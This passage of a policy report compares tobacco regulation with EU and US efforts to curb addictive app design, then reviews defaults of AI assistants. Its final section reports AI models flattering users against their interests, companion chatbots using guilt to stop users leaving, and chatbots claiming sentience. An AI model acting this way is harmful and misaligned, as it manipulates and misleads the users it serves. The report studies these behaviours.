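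The cigarette companies also knew early on about compensation. In 1975 Philip Morris researchers measured how people smoked Marlboro Lights and found that smokers took in no less smoke from them than from regular Marlboros. The company kept selling the brand as lower in tar. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the major companies had broken racketeering law by deceiving the public about the dangers of smoking, addiction and light cigarettes.

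The tobacco companies' concealment of evidence mattered more for light cigarettes than for lung cancer. Doll and Hill published their lung cancer results openly, so the companies could only encourage people to doubt them. The companies had better evidence than anyone else that smokers compensated for light cigarettes by inhaling more smoke, and they kept it to themselves. Outside researchers had published work on this compensation by the 1970s, but the FTC kept its test for another three decades, partly because officials were slow to act.

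### The cigarettes of 15 February 2007

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the FDA authority over tobacco. It also protected existing cigarettes through grandfathering, which means exempting products already on the market from a new rule. Congress set the date at 15 February 2007, the day sponsors had introduced the bill. A product's treatment depends on how it relates to that date:

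- A cigarette that was on sale then and has not changed since needs no review.
- A new or altered cigarette can qualify if its maker shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to an eligible older one. It must have the same characteristics, or differences that raise no different questions of public health.
- Any other new product needs the FDA's permission. The agency must refuse unless the maker shows that the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", as the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, explained.

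By 2007, ventilated filters were normal, so they became part of the standard against which the FDA judges new cigarettes. A company can keep selling an old brand with the holes in its filter without applying to the FDA, but if it closes them, the law treats the cigarette as a new product and the company has to apply. Electronic cigarettes, which nearly all reached the American market after 2007, have had to meet the public health test since the FDA extended its rules to them in 2016. Most researchers think they are much less harmful than cigarettes, but cigarettes on sale in 2007 have never had to pass that test.

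Congress made the exemption because more than 40 million Americans smoked, and requiring every brand to pass a health test would have banned them all and probably created a large illegal trade. The cut-off also stopped companies from introducing more appealing or more dangerous designs without review. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the bill, while rivals complained that it would preserve the company's lead.

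A stronger criticism is that the exemption has no expiry date. The FDA can set standards for both old and new cigarettes, but the Act forbids it to ban all cigarettes or require that their nicotine be reduced to zero. By mid-2025 the agency had not put into effect any rule that would significantly reduce deaths from tobacco, according to FDLI's *Is the FDA Nicotine-Reduction Rule for Cigarettes Dead?*, an article by a former FDA tobacco policy director. The only two major rules it had completed required graphic warnings on packs, and both had legal deadlines. A court struck down the first. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld a delay of the second, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule*.

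Weak enforcement can protect newer products in a similar way. In 2026 the FDA issued guidance that lets electronic cigarettes and nicotine pouches stay on sale while it considers their applications. *Campaign For Tobacco Free Kids v. FDA Complaint* (2026) argues that this is unlawful and could let thousands of unauthorised products remain on the market indefinitely. In September the FDA (2026) announced that it was reviewing its whole system for authorising new tobacco products. The longer unauthorised products stay on sale, the more users and shops will depend on them, and the harder they will be to remove.

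### The proposed limit on nicotine

On 16 January 2025, four days before President Biden left office, the FDA's *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes* (2025) proposed limiting the nicotine in cigarettes and some other smoked products to 0.70 milligrams per gram of tobacco, a reduction of roughly 95%. The limit would apply to every brand, including those on sale in 2007.

The proposal differs from light cigarettes, which contain ordinary tobacco and so let smokers get more nicotine by puffing harder. Smokers can get hardly any more nicotine that way from tobacco that contains very little. *Less nicotine, fewer cigarettes* (McDill, 2026) describes a review of 17 randomised trials with more than 5,500 participants. People given very-low-nicotine cigarettes smoked fewer per day on average in 16 of the trials, and did not smoke more in the other. The researchers also found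 no average increase in carbon monoxide, a sign of how much smoke people inhale.

These trials are good evidence against widespread compensation, but they cannot show exactly what a national rule would do, because participants could still buy ordinary cigarettes. The rule would end legal sales of those cigarettes, which might lead some smokers to buy them illegally and make it easier for others to quit. The FDA estimated that 12.9 million smokers would quit within a year and that the rule would save 4.3 million lives by 2100, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Reducing Nicotine in Cigarettes Will Reduce Addiction and Save Lives* (2026). These model projections depend on how many people would turn to illegal cigarettes.

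Manufacturers objected that the limit in effect requires zero nicotine, which the Act forbids. ITG Brands predicted the change would take at least eight to twelve years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tobacco Industry Fights Biden's Proposed Cigarette Nicotine Cut* (2025). Kozlowski, who had studied filter holes 45 years earlier, told Bloomberg Government that he expected long legal fights over what "zero" means.

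The proposal is not in force, and official documents conflict on its status. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) *Regulatory Agenda* (2025), published that September, lists it among completed actions as "withdrawn" on 21 April. But the FDA was still accepting comments that summer, and its *List of Rules and Regulations Related to Tobacco Products* still showed it as a proposed rule in mid-2026. McDill described it as under review in July 2026. The agenda cites a published notice for the proposal but none for its withdrawal. The most likely explanation is that the department has dropped the rule from its plans without formally cancelling it.

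In 2018 senior health officials in the first Trump administration called a nicotine limit their top priority for tobacco control, but the government removed it from its agenda the next year without explanation. In 2025 the second Trump administration cut the FDA team that drafted tobacco rules, so completing the nicotine rule would be difficult even if the White House supported it.

### How far the comparison with software goes

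Nicotine dependence drove much of this history by making smokers compensate and by making it costly for any one company to sell a weaker product. Infinite scroll and autoplay have a much weaker hold on people. Some participants in the Netflix experiment were ready to give up autoplay after a short time without it, and Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems explain less than a third of social media use.

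On the evidence described here, deliberate concealment is also specific to the tobacco case. Software companies may hold unpublished results of their own tests, but a company can leave the public equally ignorant by never measuring users' sleep or regret. Court orders to release documents helped expose the tobacco companies, but they would reveal little about a company that had never measured these things.

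Cigarette makers could change their products fairly quickly, because smokers finish a pack within days and buy another. Manufacturers altered blends, papers and filters many times. Smokers' dependence, the companies' sales and, after 2009, the law were harder to change. Software can change overnight, but a quick update leaves any commercial and legal obstacles in place. Frequent updates also make research harder, since a company may have changed a feed several times before anyone publishes a study of it.

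Like the smoking machine, any test that measures a product in fixed conditions can mislead if people respond by using it differently. In the Danish experiment, the six-second wait cut the number of teenagers' visits to social media much more than their total use, because each visit grew longer. A regulator that counted only visits would have overstated the benefit by more than half, and companies would have had a reason to design for fewer, longer visits. Measuring total use, sleep and regret among real users would be the equivalent of testing smokers' saliva.

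A reassuring label can do harm in software too. A parent who sees that an app has passed an official test for "healthy design" may stop looking for other ways to limit its use, much as some smokers chose a light brand instead of quitting. Regulators could reduce that risk by checking the test results against what happens to users, and by promptly withdrawing the test if the two don't match.

Grandfathering would probably work even worse for software. If a law exempted designs already in use, an existing endless feed would need no justification, while a company that replaced it with separate pages might have to prove that they were safe. Regulators would also struggle to define what they had exempted. The FDA can compare a 2007 cigarette's recipe with today's, but a company can change autoplay's countdown, its choice of videos and the way to turn it off without changing its name.

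## Changing scrolling and autoplay after they have spread

Infinite scroll and autoplay were already standard when courts and regulators began to address them, so any rule that exempted existing designs would not cover them. In 2026, people tried to change them through user lawsuits, supervision under existing law, and proposals for new laws. The table compares the leading examples as of early December 2026.

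| Route | Example | What someone has to prove | Time so far | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube | Careless design harmed one person | Over two years to a verdict, then appeals | One payment, and pressure to settle other cases |
| Supervision | European Commission's case against TikTok | The company did not properly assess and reduce risks | Two years to a preliminary finding | One company's design, across the EU |
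| New law | KIDS Act and Digital Fairness Act | Once the law is in force, mainly that a company has the feature or lacks the switch | Nearly three years from the European Parliament's request to the proposals | Every company's design, for the users the law covers |

The less anyone has to prove about harm to a particular person, the more users the change would reach.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

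In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, to pay $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The sum was split equally between compensation and punitive damages. The jury decided that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

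American law protects platforms from most claims over what their users post, so the woman's lawyers attacked the design of the products. They had to persuade at least nine of the twelve jurors that the companies had been careless, and that this was more likely than not a substantial factor in her mental health problems. A substantial factor can be one cause among several. Meta argued that her problems came from a difficult family life. YouTube argued that it was a streaming service, not a social network.

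The experiments on cutting down estimate an average effect, which has usually been small. The jury had to decide about one person, who may have suffered much more than the average user, and it could hear her testimony and read the companies' internal documents. Because the verdict concerns one person, it is weak evidence of what infinite scroll does to most people.

*Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026) reported in June that both companies had asked the judge for a new trial or a judgment overriding the jury. The judge refused, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported YouTube's appeal a few days later.

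The verdict does not require either company to change anything. Even at its 2021 revenue, Meta takes in $6 million in less than half an hour. The pressure to change comes from thousands of similar lawsuits, because this trial was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what the other claims are worth. If a thousand plaintiffs won the same sum, the companies would owe $6 billion.

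Even then, a company would have to guess what to change. A finding of negligence covers the product as a whole, so it doesn't show whether removing autoplay would have been enough. Courts can order specific changes when a plaintiff asks for them. In a separate case that March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law, and the state also sought changes to the platforms.

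### The Commission's case against TikTok

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest ones to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission, which enforces this duty, opened a case against TikTok in February 2024. On 6 February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees next.

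The Commission does not have to prove that these features harmed anyone. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had not adequately assessed how the features could harm users, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. The duty to assess possible harm makes the company that holds the data look for the evidence, which could produce evidence sooner if regulators enforced the duty early. But the Danish experiment showed that the number of times people open an app can be misleading on its own.

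The Commission also thought TikTok's protections were too weak, because users could easily dismiss its screen-time tools and its parental controls took time and skill to set up. The experiments on break reminders support the point about screen-time tools, since people often kept scrolling after a reminder.

At that stage, the Commission considered that TikTok would need to change the basic design of its service. It suggested disabling infinite scroll "over time", introducing effective breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender system. "Over time" could mean that TikTok should phase the feature out, or that the feed should stop after someone has been scrolling for a while.

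TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The maximum fine is 6% of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum about $11 billion, more than 1,800 times the Los Angeles award.

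The Commission issued further preliminary findings against TikTok in July, on the protection of minors, and in November, on how its feed can lead users into long runs of similar videos about sadness or body image. Isola (2026) argues in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the November findings also matter for other large platforms with similar feeds. The Commission had not announced a final decision on TikTok's addictive design by then, so TikTok did not yet have to change anything.

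The Commission was much quicker with a newer TikTok feature. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that gave users points for watching videos. The Commission opened a case within weeks. TikTok promised to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently, and the Commission made that promise binding 105 days after opening the case. The rewards were new, available in two countries and marginal to TikTok's business. Infinite scroll was none of those things, and the case about it had begun two months earlier. The two cases differ in other ways, but Collingridge's argument would predict this contrast.

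### What the KIDS Act would change for minors

The Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Article 9 would forbid social media and video-sharing platforms to adopt designs meant to make minors use them compulsively or too much, or likely to have that effect, according to Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*. It names several such designs:

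- autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks
- notifications meant to pull minors back to the service
- rewards for posting or livestreaming
- pressure to return regularly or lose benefits

The KIDS Act would go further than a rule about defaults by barring the design itself, although a feed with meaningful breaks would apparently still be legal. Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 had suggested that features contributing to excessive use be turned off by default for minors, which would still allow them to be turned back on.

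However, the Act's own protections apply by default to every user unless the platform has established that the person is over 18, so an adult whose age the platform doesn't know would get the version for minors. This would give platforms a strong reason to check ages. Where the law lets them estimate age instead of verifying it, many adults might return to the ordinary version without doing anything.

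The Act would also generally bar children under 13 from opening an account, and those aged 13 and 14 would need a "mini account" that a parent sets up and supervises. *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026) reports that platforms would have to cap use of these accounts at an hour a day. From 15, teenagers could open their own accounts and would keep the design protections until they turned 18. Fines could reach 6%, according to *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026).

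### The KIDS Act's rules on chatbots

The Act would require chatbot providers to avoid features that simulate personal relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (quoted in Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). The rule covers general conversational chatbots as well as AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots could no longer play the part of "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

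Children already use AI products, often without their parents knowing how much. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 970 French children and teenagers and 1,138 parents. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose AI at least once a week, while parents put the figure at 26%. Among children of that age who used AI, 14% said they confided in it.

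Roeingh asks how a provider can test for a dependency that may emerge only over time. A regulator can see whether a feed has breaks, but finding out whether a chatbot is likely to make children dependent on it requires following children for months. Until then, a provider has little evidence for deciding what the rule forbids. However, the rule would come while companies are still designing these products for children, when changing them should cost less than changing a feed that has existed for over a decade.

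### The off switch in the Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation, which applies directly in every EU country. Fernandes and Palumbo note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) that this proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

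Consumer law mostly protects people's decisions to buy things, and scrolling is usually free. The proposal deals with this by stating that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). A design that unfairly keeps someone watching can then break consumer law even if nobody spends money.

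Article 17 recognises that autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks (counts of consecutive days of use) and some AI interactions can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Its main requirement for companies is an off switch, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), an article by a policy adviser at European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups. The table compares this with the KIDS Act.

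| Feature | Minors, and users not shown to be adults (KIDS Act) | Adults (Digital Fairness Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay and endless feeds | Barred without meaningful breaks | Can be on by default, with an off switch |
| Streaks and similar pressure to return | Barred | Can be on by default, with an off switch |
| Chatbot features | Barred if likely to create emotional dependency | Some can be on by default, with an off switch |

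The Digital Fairness Act does contain a protective default, but it covers virtual currencies bought with real money. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), products aimed at minors or known to be popular with them would have to keep these currencies off for minors until a parent approved them.

The Commission had considered something similar for addictive features. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* reports that its 2025 consultation asked about an off switch and about turning the features off by default as separate options. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission rejected turning them off by default for everyone partly because this might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. In the consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in to such features. That figure excludes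 people who opposed any action, and people who answer consultations are seldom typical.

### Why the starting position matters

Netflix already offers the kind of switch that Article 17 would require, yet most participants in the autoplay experiment had left autoplay on without liking it. A rule requiring an off switch would probably change little on Netflix. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that such rules leave people to protect themselves against designs that companies test and profit from.

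To see what the choice of default depends on, suppose 1,000 viewers divide as the participants did after the experiment, so that about 500 want autoplay, 330 don't and the rest are undecided. Suppose also that only one in ten of those who dislike their setting changes it.

- On by default: 330 × 0.9, or about 300 people, have autoplay against their wishes.
- Off by default: 500 × 0.9, or 450 people, lack autoplay although they want it.

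On these numbers, leaving autoplay on suits more people. But viewers who want autoplay discover at the end of the first episode that it is off, while viewers who would rather not have it may never think about the setting. Netflix would also have much more reason to remind people that they could turn it on than that they could turn it off. If half of those who missed autoplay turned it on, only 250 would go without it, and off by default would suit more people. Having the wrong setting also matters less when autoplay is off, because the viewer only has to press a button, whereas a viewer with unwanted autoplay may lose an hour of sleep.

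The calculation would be different for a social feed, where one person's use affects others. If Felton is right that a teenager gains much more when her friends stop too, an off switch that only she uses will help her less than a rule that changes the feed for all of them. This supports treating minors differently, since the KIDS Act would change the design for a whole age group.

Domínguez de Olazábal also fears a repeat of cookie banners. Companies made refusing cookies tedious, people became annoyed with the banners, and critics used that annoyance to argue against privacy law. The proposal offers some protection against this by blacklisting ten deceptive designs, including making refusal deliberately complicated and repeatedly pressing people to reverse a decision. Article 29 also bans any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the digital fairness rules. A company that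 hid the switch would therefore break the law, but it could legally leave autoplay on if it provided a clear switch.

An off switch could also protect companies in court. A company sued over autoplay could argue that it had provided the switch the law required, much as Philip Morris pointed to the official tar test when smokers sued. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether some features that Article 17 covers might already be unlawful under the proposal's general ban on manipulative design, even with a switch, and wants the text clarified on this point.

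### Delegated acts

The deceptive designs on the blacklist would be illegal in all circumstances, so a regulator would not have to prove that they had misled anyone. Under the 2005 directive, only the European Parliament and the member states' governments could change the blacklist, and they first did so in 2019.

The Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission add or modify blacklisted designs by a delegated act, a measure the Commission adopts under powers granted by a law. The Parliament or the governments can block a delegated act within a set period, and they can withdraw the power. If companies invented a new way of hiding the cancel button, the Commission could ban it without starting a new law. Sibony and colleagues point out that Article 17, on addictive features, also delegates power to the Commission. That article mainly requires off switches, so adding a feature to it would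 presumably let users turn the feature off rather than ban it.

The main legal objection is that the EU treaties allow the Commission to change only the non-essential elements of a law in this way. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over whether a new outright ban is an essential element. If a court decided that it was, it could strike down the ban after companies had redesigned their products. The democratic objection is that the Commission would often decide in practice, because blocking an act takes more effort than not passing one.

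Sibony and colleagues, by contrast, welcome the power but think it is too narrow. It would cover only digital practices, so changing the rest of the blacklist, which also applies offline, would still require a new law. They want the power moved to Article 5 so that it covers the whole list.

Delegated acts would make it easier to act on new evidence, but they could also quickly impose a mistaken ban across the EU. The ban would stay until someone amended it, unless it had an expiry date. Removing the feature could also prevent researchers from comparing people who use it with people who don't, a comparison that might show the ban was a mistake. The Commission could reduce that risk by publishing the evidence for each new ban and letting researchers run trials with the banned design.

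### The case against intervention

Critics of intervention can first point out that the experiments on autoplay and scrolling mostly measured time and have not shown that the extra time harms people. The Commission's TikTok announcement refers to research showing that such designs "may" lead to compulsive behaviour, which fairly describes what researchers know. The Commission also estimates that the Digital Fairness Act's measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year. That figure includes the value of lost time, so it depends partly on how much of that time people would rather have spent on something else.

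The lack of evidence is a better argument against banning the features for adults than against changing their default. Adults who liked autoplay could turn it back on, so a mistaken change would do them little harm. The argument is weaker still against the duty to assess risks, since that duty is meant to supply the missing evidence.

Many people also like these features, including the Netflix participants who planned to turn autoplay back on. Before the proposal, Commission official Maria-Myrto Kanellopoulou said bans should generally be avoided, except perhaps for minors, according to AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, called for the law to balance consumer protection against competitiveness. The proposal largely follows that cautious approach for adults,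 but its weakness is that it treats keeping a feature on as evidence of liking it.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues against copying social media rules for AI. The publisher is the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies. Ambrose counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in American states and argues that many reuse ineffective measures such as age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Waiting for documented harms makes sense when evidence arrives quickly, but the evidence on infinite scroll and autoplay took a decade or more. Parental controls also depend on parents knowing what their children do, and the French survey suggests that many don't.

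The most practical objection is that the definitions are vague. "Excessive" use has no agreed threshold, and nobody has said how long a "meaningful" break must be. Researchers whose work AK Europa presented used a questionnaire to look for addictive elements on Instagram and TikTok and found at least 40 on each. A definition that broad could cover almost anything that makes a product pleasant to use. But if the list is narrow, a company can replace a listed feature with a new one that has the same effect.

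Allcott and colleagues' test compares what people would choose in advance with what they then do, which would give regulators something firmer to measure. Companies could run it before launch, and regulators could repeat it whenever the design changed. Article 17 would need to require companies to run the test and publish the results, but it would not need a longer list of features.

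## The defaults of AI assistants and what is known of their effects

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have fewer switches than a social network, but they behave in consistent ways unless someone tells them otherwise. They answer in conversation, refer to themselves as "I", tend to agree with the user and often end with an offer to do more. These behaviours are defaults in the same sense as autoplay. Companies set them in several ways:

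- Training adjusts the model itself. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and the company trains the model to produce more of the kind they preferred.
- A system prompt is a set of written instructions that the company places before each conversation, usually out of the user's sight.
- The interface is the program around the model. It determines, for example, whether the company saves the chat.

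A company can change a system prompt or an interface by editing text or a setting. Behaviour that comes from training is harder to identify, because the company may not have intended it. To get a neutral assistant for their experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had to run each answer through the model again to remove leftover praise and validation, because leaving out any instruction to agree was not enough.

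The table lists the main defaults. The dates are approximate.

| Default | Where companies mainly set it | Common since | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended chat | Interface and training | Late 2022 | Hardly anything about the chat form on its own |
| Human-like first-person persona | Training and system prompt | Late 2022, warmer since | More attachment, no change in well-being over a month |
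| Agreement and flattery | Training | 2023 | Less willingness to apologise, slightly lower satisfaction with other people |
| Closing questions and offers | Training and system prompt | 2025 | Effects of similar tactics in companion apps |
| Memory of earlier chats | Interface | 2024–2025 | Mostly no effect in a one-month trial |
| Use of chats for training | Company policy and interface | Late 2022 | Little about effects on users |
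| AI features inside other products | The other product's interface | 2024 | Fewer clicks on search results |

### The chat window

Conversation is only one way of offering AI to the public. Ghosh, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that the industry converged on it after ChatGPT's release. Earlier AI mostly worked inside specialised tools, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and FourCastNet, which forecasts the weather. Researchers had known since the 1960s that conversation with a computer affects people strongly. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a simple pattern-matching program, imitated a therapist, and people felt understood by it even when they knew how it worked.

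Ghosh and colleagues make several objections to the chat format. A search engine lists sources that the user can compare, while a chatbot usually gives one answer that looks complete and does not show which views it leaves out. The friendly exchange also discourages people from challenging what they read. Because one window serves every purpose, someone who came for homework help can drift into talking about a personal crisis.

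The last objection is the most specific to chat, since few other tools are used for both homework and emotional troubles. Other objections in the paper, such as data centres' water use, would apply to any popular AI product. To isolate the effect of the chat format, researchers could give two groups the same model, one through a chat window and the other through a page that returns several short answers with their sources.

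The chat form is an industry-wide default that users cannot switch off. Its spread does not prove that people would have preferred something else. Ghosh and colleagues accept that plain language makes AI usable for people without technical skills, which is a good reason for the design to have become standard.

### A persona that seeks a relationship

Assistants have also become warmer. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for what they call relationship-seeking, which includes humour, simulated emotion and claims of personal experience. Another AI model scored the answers from 1 to 10, and the average score rose by about one point a year.

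They then ran a trial with 2,028 British adults, who talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They set the model's warmth at five levels, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm), by directly altering its internal calculations. Level 0 was the unaltered model. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics, and gave only some of the models access to earlier chats.

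In the first session, people rated the warm versions about 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was four points. Over the same month, people became sadder at the end of conversations, and those using warm versions were about six points sadder than those using cold ones. After four weeks, warmth had made no measurable difference to people's emotional health. Their social health differed by 0.04 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance.

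About 23% of participants came to want the model more while liking it less. The researchers estimated that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one. The pattern resembles the combination of habit and weak self-control that Allcott and colleagues found on social media, but the evidence here is weaker because four weeks of ratings are a noisy basis for classifying individuals, and much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the model.

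People found a warmth of about 0.5 most appealing and were put off by the warmest version. The typical model released in 2025 had a warmth of about 0.28, so a company that judged its assistant by users' ratings still had a reason to make it warmer. Kirk and colleagues point out that companies usually train models on ratings of single conversations, where warmth is most appealing.

Other evidence links human-like behaviour to longer use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the records of chatbot users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots. On average, the rest of a conversation was more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest, and over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations, and people who were already deeply involved may have prompted such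 messages.

### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that many users found excessively flattering, but milder forms are common. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

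In one of their experiments, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI model over eight rounds. Half talked to a model that took their side and half to one that did not. On a seven-point scale, people whose model agreed with them rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than the other group did, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the answers higher and were more likely to want to use the model again. The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* under the same title had three experiments and 2,405 participants.

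The effect could reinforce itself if companies train on users' ratings, because people would give high ratings to the agreement that misled them. But a single conversation about an old quarrel cannot show what happens to people who ask an assistant for advice every week.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a longer trial with 1,364 American adults. Over three weeks, each person in three of the groups had 12 sessions discussing personal matters with a model that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, while a fourth group had no AI. By the end, people with the agreeable model felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social contact than people with the neutral model, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7. They spent no less time with others, and their sense of being understood by other people did not clearly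 change.

The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers chose topics in which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The group without AI completed surveys only at the start and end, so the weekly results compare only the styles of AI. Cheng and Lee worked on both studies, so confirmation from an unconnected group would be valuable.

In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the agreeable model. They tended to find it easier to talk to and more understanding than the others, but no more likely to give useful advice.

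Sycophancy would not count as addictive for this majority under Allcott and colleagues' test, which is based on what people would choose in advance. The test works for autoplay because people can often tell when they have watched too long, but someone whose assistant has convinced them that they were right has little reason to regret the conversation. A regulator would need to measure effects on judgement and relationships as well as the time people spend. Letting users choose a style would help the other 45%, but many in the majority would still pick the agreeable one.

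### Endings that invite another turn

The end of an answer is a stopping cue, since the user has what they asked for. ChatGPT and Claude frequently end with another question or a suggested next step, according to *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties organisation in Washington. More recently, ChatGPT has sometimes ended with a teaser, which mentions something interesting and offers to reveal it. The report calls this chatbots' version of infinite scroll.

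The comparison is only partly right, because an autoplayed episode starts if the viewer does nothing, whereas a chatbot's user has to reply. Many closing questions are also useful. For example, a person asking about furniture may need to give the size of the room. Teasers are harder to defend, since the assistant could have included the information.

The closest measurements come from companion apps. Joshi and colleagues describe work by Julian De Freitas and others, which found that when users tried to leave, the chatbot used guilt or the fear of missing out to keep them in 37% of cases. These tactics increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), five of the six apps in the audit used them. The largest increase probably started from a low base, because most people send few messages after saying goodbye.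 Wording at the end of a conversation can change how long people stay, but a polite offer of help in ChatGPT is likely to have a much weaker effect.

Protective features can have the same bias. ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break during a long session. In the version that Joshi and colleagues reproduce, the button to continue is large and black, while the option to stop is plain text reading "This was helpful".

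### Memory, stored chats and built-in AI

Memory became a standard feature more gradually. OpenAI began testing it in ChatGPT in February 2024 and in April 2025 let the assistant draw on a user's past conversations. Critics expect memory to deepen attachment. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people noticed memory easily, but it mostly had no effect. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a warm version thought it much more personalised than those with a cold one did. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood over three weeks even though the model kept no record of earlier sessions. Switching memory off by default would protect privacy but might therefore do little about attachment. These trials lasted only a few weeks, though, and a product that remembers years of conversations may affect people differently.

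ChatGPT saves chats unless users delete them or choose a temporary chat, and major providers commonly train on consumers' chats unless they opt out. Anthropic adopted the same default in 2025. Meta AI offers no way to opt out of training, according to Joshi and colleagues. As with Facebook's early profiles, the setting itself causes the exposure, so researchers do not have to show that it changes anyone's behaviour, though it would be useful to measure how many people know about it. Opting out can also have drawbacks. One academic reported losing two years of work when turning off ChatGPT's data option deleted the chat history.

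In 2024 Meta added its AI assistant to the search bars of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and Google began showing AI summaries above search results to all American users. The default effect works here much as it did with autoplay, because people get the feature in a product they already use, without looking for it.

The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, and in 15% of visits to pages without one. The summaries may not explain the whole gap, because Google chooses which searches get one, and some of those searches may have needed fewer clicks anyway. The figures also don't measure whether people learned less or found the answer faster.

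### Trials of emotional reliance

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published their first large trial of emotional reliance on AI, which was also the first by anyone, in March 2025, 28 months after ChatGPT's release. This evidence lag was much shorter than autoplay's. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes how 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days, about personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. People who used it more ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable.

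The trial does not establish that extensive use can increase loneliness, though Joshi and colleagues cite it as showing this. The researchers randomly assigned the topic and the form of the chatbot, but participants decided how much to use it, so lonely people may simply have talked to it for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

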